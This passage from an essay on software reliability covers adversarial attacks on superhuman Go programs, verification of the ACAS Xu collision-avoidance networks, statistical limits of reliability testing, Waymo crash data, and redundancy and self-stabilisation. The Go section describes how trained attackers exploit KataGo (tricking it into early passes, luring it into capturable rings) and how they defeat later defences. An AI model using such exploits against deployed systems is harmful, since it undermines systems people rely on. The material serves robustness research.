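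When a student asked Stuart Kauffman how to select against unwanted side effects, he replied that you can't. This is true of side effects that nobody has thought of, since a score cannot penalise something it does not measure. But engineers can penalise any side effect they know how to detect, and they can restrict the candidates so that some side effects cannot occur.

Parasites solve only part of this problem. They search for situations where the program fails, but people still define failure. Suppose the parasites of an evolved autopilot score a point whenever the simulated plane crashes. An autopilot that avoids every crash by turning violently enough to injure passengers would then get a perfect score, even against parasites that are better at causing crashes.

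### Superhuman Go programs and their attackers

The board game Go allows a fairer test of Hillis's claim because its rules determine exactly who has won. Two players take turns placing stones, capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. If a Go program still has serious weaknesses after long training, the cause is probably not an incomplete definition of failure.

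The strongest Go programs are trained, not evolved. KataGo, released by the programmer David Wu in 2019, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who will win. It trains by playing against itself, so its opponent is always exactly as strong as it is. Before each move, it looks ahead through many possible continuations and finds better moves than the network would suggest alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict those better moves. The amount of looking ahead is measured in visits, and a few dozen visits per move are enough for superhuman play. In the experiments below, the network stays fixed during play.

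Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze the Go program KataGo and trained another program solely to beat it. Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, although its training used only 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. After the researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule about passing, this attacker lost every game, and they then trained another.

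The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

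Human amateurs could easily beat the attacker at Go. But one of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without computer help. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, though professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years.

Hillis wanted programs to face specialised adversaries while they were still developing. KataGo had trained only against itself, so this was not yet a full test of his proposal. In December 2022 KataGo's developers took a step in that direction by starting a small share of its training games from positions containing such rings. The old attacker soon stopped winning. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers that beat the improved versions too. One won without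 forming a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recovering. This attacker won 91 per cent of games against KataGo at 512 visits, though it did less well when KataGo searched further.

They also ran an arms race similar to Hillis's. In each of nine rounds, a defender trained against the latest attacker until the defender stopped improving, and the attacker then trained against the new defender. With a moderate amount of search, the defenders usually beat the attackers they had trained against. The last defender also beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds.

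It was still not safe, however. The attacker from the ninth round won 42 per cent of games against it even at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, which had never played any of the earlier defenders, won 81 per cent at 512 visits after training with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender. Both still captured rings, which differed from the old ones in ways a human player would hardly notice.

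The third defence was a different kind of neural network. KataGo's network was convolutional, so most of its layers combined information only from neighbouring points, and this seemed a plausible reason for its trouble with large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a strong Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but the program had the same weakness.

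| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no special defence | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022, no special defence | 10,000,000 | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
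| Defender after nine rounds, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Defender after nine rounds, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Defender after nine rounds, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

Comparing the win rates requires accounting for the number of visits. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research, reports that the attacker of the December 2023 network won 27 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, less than half its rate at 4,096. The defences made attacks harder, but a newly trained attacker still succeeded against each of these programs.

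Ju, Wu and colleagues reduced the weakness further by combining convolutional and transformer layers, as described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025). On 24 recorded games by the original ring attacker, this lowered their measure of the attack's chance of success from 70 to 24 per cent. But they did not train a new attacker against the new network, and the earlier experiments had shown that defending against a known attack is easier than defending against a new one.

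KataGo's creator, David Wu, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge, because its developers added many examples by hand. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with so many other features of a position that some configuration will always be missing from the training data. He adds that people usually grasp the idea after a few examples.

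KataGo has since moved to transformers. In September 2026 its public training site reported that training with the new models appeared fast and healthy. There seems to be no published attack on them yet, but they are so new that this is weak evidence of robustness.

The Go experiments support part of Hillis's claim. Specialised adversaries found a serious fault that years of self-play and human use had missed, and training against them largely removed the versions they had found. But surviving such attacks does not show that a program has few faults left. After nine rounds, an engineer could not have told from the defender's record of wins how easily the next attacker could beat it. Engineers can run the 65,536 tests on a sorting network that survives its parasites, but they have no comparable final test for a Go program.

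A supporter of Hillis could reasonably object that nine rounds are not many, since Hillis imagined thousands of full-time adversaries. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might produce a fully robust program. Computation limited their experiment, because training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Attackers that were more varied and took less computation to train might change the result, so the experiments have not refuted the claim for all possible arms races.

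An aeroplane does not usually face an opponent that studies its weaknesses, which limits what the win rates mean. A fault that an attacker can trigger in most games may almost never occur in ordinary ones, so the attacks show that the fault exists without showing how often it would cause harm. But Hillis's case for evolved flight software relied on adversaries to find its faults. If a new adversary regularly finds faults that the old ones missed, engineers cannot treat survival as evidence that such faults are absent.

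### What can be proved about a trained network

Failing to find a weakness does not show that there is none, but researchers have been able to prove that none exists for some trained networks. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its designers calculated the best advice for a very large number of situations and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table.

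Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles that describe its position and direction, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to either side, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. These inputs make the network much easier to specify than a pedestrian detector, because an engineer can define "directly ahead and approaching" exactly using distances and angles.

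The networks consist of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by weights that training has set, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. A toy network shows how a verifier can reason about infinitely many inputs at once. It has one input, *x*, and two units:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 1)

and its output is a − b. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1 when *x* lies between 0 and 3.

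A verifier can start by calculating each unit's range. Here *a* lies between 0 and 3 and *b* between 0 and 2, so the output lies between −2 and 3. This range is correct but not precise enough, because the calculation doesn't account for *a* and *b* depending on the same *x*. The verifier therefore considers two cases. If *x* is at most 1, then *b* is zero and the output equals *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is greater than 1, both units are active and the output is x − (x − 1) = 1. The property holds in both cases, which together cover every value in the range.

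An ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, each of which can be active or inactive, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), too many to check one by one. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier that splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. They proved, among other properties, that many of the networks will not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The verifier also found inputs that violated some other properties, and it ran out of time on a few questions.

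A counterexample of this kind is much more useful than a failed test, because the verifier searches the entire range that the property covers. If it finishes without finding a counterexample, none exists in its model of the network. The Go attackers cannot offer that guarantee, but Hillis could get it for his sorting networks by exhaustive testing. The guarantee does not depend on how the network was trained, just as the zero-one principle does not depend on where a sorting network came from.

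These proofs have the same kinds of limits as proofs about ordinary programs. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round their results. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used these rounding errors to find inputs that changed the answers of image-recognition networks, even though a verifier had ruled out such changes. The first proof about the midpoint calculation fell short in a similar way.

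The properties are also narrower than the purpose of the system. A proof that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in a certain situation does not show that the turn it advises will keep the aircraft apart. To show that, engineers need a model of how both aircraft move, how quickly they respond to advice, and what the network will advise a second later. The network may also give poor advice in situations that the properties do not cover.

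Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. Researchers compare them every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, where the best tools now solve most of the ACAS Xu problems within minutes. The 2025 problem set also included much larger networks, up to VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, more than ten thousand times as many as one ACAS Xu network. But the properties checked on such large networks are usually very modest. A typical one is that tiny changes to a particular picture do not alter the network's answer. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier has achieved unless one also knows how much of the input space the property covers.

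Go shows that verification can be infeasible even when the specification is exact. The requirement that KataGo never misjudge who is winning is easy to state, but proving that KataGo meets it would require knowing who is winning in every position, assuming perfect play. KataGo usually plays on a 19 × 19 board. According to Wu's interview with Go Magic, the largest board that anyone has rigorously solved is 5 × 5, or possibly 5 × 6, and a proof for 7 × 7 is probably beyond present computers.

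## How much reliability testing and service records can establish

An engineer who cannot prove that a program is free of faults can still try to measure how often it fails, by running it under conditions like those of real use and counting the failures. The measured failure rate would be a fair way to compare evolved and hand-written software, since failures are counted the same way however the program was made. The difficulty is that this testing takes a long time.

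### Waiting for a failure

Butler and Finelli calculate the time needed for a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. If the failure rate is constant, the probability of a failure within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/μ), where μ is the mean time to failure. Setting this probability to 10⁻⁹ for *t* = 10 gives

μ = 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

If *n* copies run at once and engineers replace each copy that fails, the expected time until *r* failures is μ × r / n, where μ is the mean time to failure of one copy. Here μ is 1.14 million years, so ten copies would take 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years, on average to produce one failure. Butler and Finelli thought fault-tolerant computers would usually be too expensive to test more than ten at once, but even 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

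One failure would also leave the rate very uncertain. A standard 95 per cent interval would run from about one-fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times that rate.

Engineers would rather see no failures at all, which takes even longer to test. If a system fails at a rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for *t* hours without failure is e^(−λt), which drops to 5 per cent when λt is about 3. Engineers therefore need about 3/λ hours of failure-free running to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no worse than λ. This is called the rule of three. For the flight system, λ is 10⁻¹⁰ and the test takes 30 billion hours. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one failure occurs during the test, 95 per cent confidence requires about 4.7/λ hours.

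### Finding and fixing faults

A supporter of testing could object that engineers fix the faults they find, so the program at the end of a test should be more reliable than its test record indicates. Reliability growth models use this trend of improvement to predict the failure rate of the final version.

Butler and Finelli applied such a model to an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who had recorded how six programs improved as bugs were removed. In program A1, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first removal to 0.00077 after the sixth. On a logarithmic scale, the probabilities after each removal lie near a straight line, and each removal cuts the probability to about a quarter. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second needs a failure probability below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the line continued that far, removing 23 bugs would be enough.

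However, engineers have to find the 23rd bug before they can remove it. According to the model, it affects about one input in 107 trillion, so at ten inputs a second it would take 340,000 years on average to appear. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Debugging therefore has the same limit as life testing, because rarer faults take longer to find.

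Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found the same diminishing returns in real projects. One command and control system had an estimated mean time to failure of 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing, and 1,054 seconds after 74,364 seconds of testing. The estimate rose less than fourfold even though total testing time had grown nearly twelvefold. Testing tends to reveal frequent faults early, so the remaining ones are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood also cites data from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear about once in 5,000 years.

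A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the earlier record puts no limit on how serious that fault is. For safety-critical software, Littlewood therefore considers it prudent to treat the program as new after each fix and count only the failure-free running since then.

By that standard, most of the tests in an evolved program's history were run on different programs, because each mutation or exchange of pieces changes the program. A new program may well resemble its parents, but engineers would need separate grounds for believing that the latest change was harmless.

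### Testing faster than real time

Butler and Finelli's figures mostly assume that tests run at the speed of real use, but computers can now run some programs far faster. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes tests of a control algorithm already in service. One processor core could run it about a million times a second, or 320 times a second if it also checked each answer against a formal specification. At the higher speed, one core would take 3.4 years to reach the last bug in A1. With checking, 10,000 cores would take about a year. So for small programs, computing power is no longer the main obstacle to testing them.

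It is harder to know whether the simulated inputs match the real ones. Suppose two airspeed sensors ice up together once in a million flight hours, and the simulator does not include this hazard. A controller that crashes the plane whenever this happens has a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the aviation limit, but it could still complete ten billion simulated hours without a failure. Hillis's parasites would not help, because they cannot test for a hazard that the simulator lacks.

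To rule out such omissions by observation alone, engineers would have to watch the real environment long enough to see events that occur less than once in a billion hours, which would take as long as the life test they wanted to avoid. Ashmore acknowledges that his method depends on test inputs that reflect actual use. It also depends on test hardware that behaves like the real hardware and an automatic way to check the answers.

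### What prior evidence has to contribute

A confidence level describes how often a bad system would pass the test, but passengers want to know how likely a system that passed is to fail. To calculate that, engineers have to specify a prior, which is how plausible they considered each failure rate before the test.

Littlewood and Strigini worked out what a clean record is worth to someone with almost no prior information. As Littlewood summarises their result, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has only an even chance of surviving another t₀ hours. One way to derive this is to give every failure rate equal weight beforehand. After t₀ clean hours, the weight of a rate λ is proportional to e^(−λt₀), because high rates would probably have caused a failure by then. Averaging the chance of survival over these weights gives

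P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

which is one half when *t* equals t₀.

The same formula can include evidence from outside the test. If that evidence is worth *b* hours of failure-free running, b + t₀ replaces t₀. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, the test lasts a thousand hours and the required median time to failure is a million hours, so *b* has to be 999,000, which is 99.9 per cent of the total.

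An engineer could reasonably reject the equal weighting as too pessimistic. It treats a rate between one and two failures an hour as no less plausible than a rate between zero and one. But a different prior would not make the test itself more informative, as the chances of passing a test of 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years, make clear:

| True failure rate per hour | Chance of no failure in 100,000 hours |
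|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.005% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 37% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 90% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 99% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.99% |

A test with no failures all but rules out a failure rate of 10⁻⁴. It hardly distinguishes 10⁻⁷ from 10⁻⁹, since a system with either rate would almost certainly pass. Engineers therefore need evidence from outside the test to conclude that the rate is 10⁻⁹.

### Consequences for both camps

Test results cannot show that an evolved program is ultrareliable, however adversarial the tests were. The same is true of a conventional program unless its structure provides the missing evidence. Having several versions vote does not solve the problem, because engineers would still have to show that the versions rarely fail together.

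Conventional engineers often base their confidence on the quality of their development process. Littlewood quotes a 1992 guideline for aviation software that prescribes good practice but sets no numerical requirement for software errors, because the available methods could not estimate them with enough confidence. He accepts that good practice is necessary but finds no evidence that it is sufficient. Even a process with an excellent average record could produce a bad program.

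Proof is stronger evidence, but Littlewood points out that if a proof turns out to be wrong, engineers know nothing about the true failure rate. Butler and Finelli also admit that no experiment can show whether formal verification or voting among versions works better at these levels. They write that the choice must rest on "either extrapolation or nonexperimental reasoning". This is awkward for Butler, who elsewhere insists on formal verification for life-critical software.

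The two camps are still not on an equal footing. The argument that 65,536 tests are enough for a 16-input sorting network is also nonexperimental, and it is conclusive. Nonexperimental reasoning can be very strong when it is about a precise model that people can check. The claim that software hardened by parasites will also withstand any real-world conditions is an extrapolation with no such argument to support it, and the Go experiments give reason to doubt it.

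Guessing a failure rate can misdirect engineers' effort even if nobody tests the guess. Ashmore gives the example of a system that fails if component C fails, or if both the software and its mechanical backup fail. C fails with a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the backup with 10⁻². If engineers assign the software an implausibly low 10⁻³¹, C looks like the only part worth improving. If they can justify only 10⁻² for the software, the software and its backup fail together with a probability of 10⁻⁴, ten times that of C, so they would do better to improve the software or its backup.

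Software may be ultrareliable even if engineers cannot demonstrate this before it enters service, and Littlewood distinguishes between achieving such reliability and demonstrating it. The makers of some civil aircraft made safety claims that service records later vindicated, but equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket. Even in service, a fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 200 years without a failure to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95 per cent confidence.

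### Where testing is enough

Many life-critical systems have less demanding requirements. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has to shut down the reactor when something goes wrong, so engineers measure its reliability by the probability of failure per demand rather than the failure rate per hour. To claim with 99 per cent confidence that this probability is no worse than 10⁻³, they need about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure, or about 46,000 for 10⁻⁴.

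Sizewell's main software, about 100,000 lines long, was originally required to have a probability of failure on demand of no more than 10⁻⁴. According to Littlewood, experts judged that the evidence from its development, analysis and testing supported only 10⁻³, partly because the tests were not a representative sample of real demands. A review of the plant's safety case then found that 10⁻³ was enough. After the plant was licensed, engineers ran a statistical test on the scale needed for 10⁻⁴.

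Such tests are feasible because demands are rare in service but quick to simulate. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing could show that a system receiving one input a month meets even the aviation target, if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight controller handles at least ten inputs a second, so testing it at that speed saves no time.

Some programs are small enough to test completely. Ashmore estimates that a 32-core computer could run every combination of three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags through a program within a day. For a program that only has to trigger a shutdown, it may be enough to test every input that should trigger one, if there are no more than a few million. Such a test would not show how often the program shuts the system down unnecessarily.

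### Driverless cars and the human death rate

Road deaths are frequent enough to measure their rate using a large fleet. In the early 2020s, the United States recorded about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, covering that distance takes 3.3 million hours, so the rate is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. That is only four times the upper limit of the ultrareliable range, but 400 times the figure aviation uses for a catastrophic failure.

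By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need about 230 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than this average. Showing that its death rate was at least 80 per cent lower would take about 1.15 billion miles without a death. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes much less driving.

The best-documented fleet belongs to Waymo, a sister company of Google whose driving software includes trained neural networks. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reported that Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. According to Waymo, the total had reached 271.3 million by June 2026.

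Waymo compares its cars with all human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, including old cars and those with drunk drivers. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32 per cent of them are not reported to the police. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) made an earlier comparison, covering the first 56.7 million miles, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*.

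| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation on those counts, which leaves out uncertainty in the human rates, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

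The results for single cities need more care. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes in both Atlanta and Los Angeles, because it had none in either city. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and a fleet just as dangerous would have a 15 per cent chance of having none. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

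Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its total exceeds 230 million miles, but that would be enough only for a comparison with the national average, and only if there had been no deaths. The evidence that its cars reduce deaths is therefore indirect and rests mainly on the large drop in serious crashes.

### Independent checks and criticism

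The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, made its own comparison using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. For IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and kept 22 per cent of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of the crashes they kept, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. That is a reduction of 68 per cent, with an interval of roughly 60 to 75 per cent if the human rate is treated as exact.

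IIHS found 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The overall results varied by city, with 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute also warned that the federal reporting system could not support continuous monitoring of a much larger fleet. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

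Automatic emergency braking can explain only part of Waymo's reduction in crashes, though some critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing cars full of expensive sensors with the average human-driven car mainly demonstrates the value of such braking. Emergency braking mostly prevents rear-end collisions, which Waymo reduced by only 48 per cent. Its largest reduction was at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404. Waymo also cites a study conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021.

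The critics are right that the average driver is a low standard. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a higher one, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that aggregate figures can serve as public relations and obscure unusual cases. An average can indeed hide a rare situation in which the cars do much worse than people.

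The record also covers only the conditions in which the cars drove. The data exclude freeways and include no appreciable snow. The cars can signal a remote human for help in difficult situations, so the figures reflect the whole service, not just its software.

### What a software update does to the record

Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software and hardware, and its own figures suggest that these did not all perform alike. An earlier Waymo dataset of 71.1 million miles included 34 crashes with an airbag deployment, or 0.48 per million miles. By June 2026 the total was 80 such crashes in 271.3 million miles, which leaves 46 in the later 200 million or so, or 0.23 per million. The combined rate of 0.29 describes neither period well, though changes in the mix of cities or in the method may explain some of the difference between them.

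An improving trend is reassuring, but Littlewood's advice about fixes also applies to updates. If engineers treat each update as a new program, the count of miles starts again at zero. Waymo reported in June 2026 that its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week. If the whole fleet switched to a new release, that release would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash, or less than four weeks of driving, to show that it was no worse than human drivers. To show that it was at least as safe as the fleet's record so far, it would need about 270 million miles without one, which would take well over a year. For deaths, even showing that it matched the national average for human drivers would take more than a year.

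Frequent updates may therefore replace a release before it has built up its own record. Waymo says it evaluates each release against acceptance criteria before deployment, rather than relying on the combined figures to approve new software. It sets out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. A long series of safe releases supports confidence in that process, but one bad release could still reach thousands of cars before the fault showed up in its record.

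## Redundancy, self-repair and failures that strike together

When nobody can show that a single component is reliable enough, engineers often install several, so that the system keeps working if one fails. Organisms do much the same. Redundancy is the biological-style practice that conventional engineers use most. How much it helps depends on whether the parts fail at different times or together.

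### Spare parts, substitutes and repair

Sussman's *Building Robust Systems* (2007) compares engineering practice with several ways that living things survive the failure of their parts. The simplest way is redundancy, or having more of the same part than necessary. A person who loses a kidney suffers no obvious incapacity, because one kidney has capacity to spare. Another is degeneracy, where different mechanisms can do the same job. The body can get its energy from carbohydrates, fats or proteins, and it digests each differently.

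Degeneracy protects against causes that would disable every copy of one mechanism. A poison that destroys kidney tissue will probably damage both kidneys, but someone who runs out of carbohydrates can still burn fat.

Organisms also repair themselves. Cells that get too little oxygen release hormones that make blood vessels grow towards them, so the body can supply the new tissue in a wound without a plan for where each vessel should go.

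Repair makes a spare part far more useful. Suppose a plant runs two cooling pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails on average once in 1,000 hours. Without repair, the first failure comes after 500 hours on average and the second comes 1,000 hours after that, so the cooling lasts 1,500 hours. If a crew replaces a failed pump within ten hours, the other pump has only about a 1 per cent chance of failing in the meantime, and the cooling lasts about 50,000 hours on average. But somebody has to notice the first failure, which is easy to miss because the plant runs just as well on one pump.

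Sussman likewise considers constant self-monitoring essential to repair. He finds little of it in engineered systems, with exceptions such as operating systems that check their files and rebuild damaged structures. He also thinks engineers almost never build in degeneracy on purpose. In *Conscientious Software*, Gabriel and Goldman propose that every large program have a separate part that only tests and repairs the rest to keep it running. They don't measure whether such programs fail less often.

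### Three-way voting

A stopped pump is easy to recognise, but a wrong number from a computer can look just like a right one. If two computers disagree, at least one is wrong, but nobody can tell which. With three, the system can use the answer that at least two give.

Suppose each computer gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, independently of the others. The vote fails if two or three of them are wrong. There are three possible pairs, and the probability that a particular pair is wrong while the third computer is right is p²(1 − p). The probability that all three are wrong is p³. Together this gives

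P(vote fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

when *p* is small. If each computer is wrong once in 100 times, the vote fails about three times in 10,000. If each is wrong half the time, voting gains nothing, and with even worse computers it does harm.

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by repeating such votes throughout the machine. If each step of a 100-step calculation goes wrong with probability 0.01, the calculation has a 63 per cent chance of at least one error. Three copies that vote only at the end do even worse, because there is a 70 per cent chance that two or more of them have gone wrong. If they vote after every step, each step fails with a probability of only 0.0003, and the whole calculation fails about 3 per cent of the time. The voters can fail too, but engineers can triple them as well and count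 each voter's errors with those of the copy it serves.

### Ackley's unreliable card sorter

Von Neumann predicted in 1948 that future computers would have to tolerate faults in every operation, as Ackley recounts in *Beyond efficiency* (2013). Ackley complains that most programmers still assume perfect hardware and care only about correctness and efficiency. Efficient programs avoid repeating work, which in his view removes the redundancy that would let them recover from an error.

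He demonstrated this by sorting a shuffled deck of 52 cards with three well-known methods. Bubble sort passes through the deck repeatedly, swapping neighbouring cards that are in the wrong order. Quick sort picks one card, divides the others into those below it and those above it, and then sorts each group in the same way. Merge sort sorts small groups of cards and combines them into larger ones. Bubble sort is too slow for long lists. Ackley's laptop sorted a billion items in under ten minutes with quick sort, but bubble sort would have taken years.

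In the demonstration, all three methods compared cards using a faulty component that gave a random answer in 10 per cent of comparisons and the correct answer otherwise. Ackley scored each result by adding up how far every card was from its proper place, so a sorted deck scored 0 and a reversed deck 1,352. Over 1,000 shuffled decks, bubble sort had by far the lowest average error.

A wrong comparison does little damage in bubble sort because it moves a card by only one place, and a later pass will probably correct it. In quick sort, a wrong comparison can put a card in the wrong group, and the program never compares it with the cards in the other group again.

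Ackley then also made the comparator "sticky", so that half the time it repeated its previous answer. Bubble sort's error rose to nearly 90, or less than two places per card. Quick sort's error exceeded 550 and merge sort's exceeded 650. A randomly shuffled deck averages about 900, so the two efficient methods had done surprisingly little sorting.

He also reported a result that weakens his case. With the original comparator, quick sort and merge sort became competitive with bubble sort when they made each comparison six times and took the most common answer. Ackley called this "a cheap hack" because it suited only one kind of fault. With the sticky comparator, both repeated versions still had errors above 250. One would expect this from the voting formula, because six answers from a component that keeps repeating itself are not independent.

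However, the demonstration leaves out the number of comparisons. For 52 cards, a bubble sort that completes all its passes makes at least 1,326 comparisons, while merge sort makes about 230. Running merge sort six times takes about 1,400. In the simple case, bubble sort was more accurate largely because it made more comparisons.

Elmenreich, Ibounig and Fehérvári (2009) measured both accuracy and the number of comparisons in *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms*. Their comparator was most likely to confuse numbers that were close together. Bubble sort was again more accurate than merge sort, but it needed many more comparisons. A round-robin tournament, which compares every pair once and ranks the items by their wins, was more accurate than bubble sort and needed fewer comparisons. Insertion sort, which puts one item at a time into its place in a growing list,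 was slow and inaccurate because one wrong answer could upset the positions of many other items. So extra work makes a program more robust only if later answers can overrule a wrong one.

Ackley's demonstration also limited the faults to the comparator, while the memory and the program's own instructions worked perfectly. The score gave credit for a nearly sorted deck, but a reactor shutdown program that gives a nearly correct answer may still have failed. The programs were hand-written, so the demonstration supports redundancy but provides no evidence about evolution or training.

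### A ring that repairs itself

Ackley admires self-stabilisation, a technique that looks biological but comes with a proof. In *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control* (1974), Dijkstra calls a system self-stabilising if it is certain to return to proper operation in a finite number of steps from any starting state. Such a system will therefore recover without outside help even if a fault completely scrambles its memory.

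One of his examples is a ring of machines that take turns to use something they share, such as a radio channel. Take four machines, numbered 0 to 3, each of which stores a number from 0 to 3 and can read the number of the machine on its left. Machine 0's left neighbour is machine 3. The rules are:

- Machine 0 has permission to use the channel when its number equals its left neighbour's. To give up permission, it adds 1 to its own number, going from 3 back to 0.
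- Every other machine has permission when its number differs from its left neighbour's. To give up permission, it copies that neighbour's number.

In normal operation, exactly one machine has permission. If all four numbers are 0, machine 0 has it. After machine 0 changes its number to 1, permission passes to machine 1, then to machine 2, machine 3 and back to machine 0.

Now suppose a power surge changes the numbers to 2, 0, 3, 1. Three machines suddenly have permission at once. They may move in any order, and this is one possibility:

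| Move | Numbers of machines 0 to 3 | Machines with permission |
|---|---|---|
| After the surge | 2, 0, 3, 1 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Machine 3 copies machine 2 | 2, 0, 3, 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Machine 2 copies machine 1 | 2, 0, 0, 3 | 1 and 3 |
| Machine 3 copies machine 2 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

The ring also recovers from every other starting state, whatever order the machines move in. It can never get stuck, because if machines 1 to 3 all match their left neighbours, all four numbers are equal and machine 0 has permission. Machines 1 to 3 cannot keep moving forever without machine 0, because they only copy their left neighbours' numbers until all four are equal.

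Machine 0 therefore keeps getting turns. The other three machines hold at most three different numbers, so they lack at least one of the four possible numbers. Unless machine 0 already holds that missing number, it reaches it within three of its own moves. No other machine can get the number first, because the others only copy. Machine 0 must then wait until machine 3 holds the same number, which can reach machine 3 only through machines 1 and 2. At that point all four numbers are equal, exactly one machine has permission, and normal operation has resumed.

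The special rule for machine 0 is essential. Dijkstra's *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control* (1973) explains why, using a ring of four identical machines. If opposite machines start with the same number and always move one right after the other, the two halves of the ring keep matching, and the ring can go on forever without settling on a single machine. Dijkstra spent months unsure whether to look for a solution or for a proof that none existed.

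Computers can check such arguments too. Merz reports a machine-checked proof for one of Dijkstra's self-stabilizing protocols in *On the Verification of a Self-Stabilizing Algorithm*. Self-repair and formal verification are therefore compatible, although advocates of each often treat them as alternatives.

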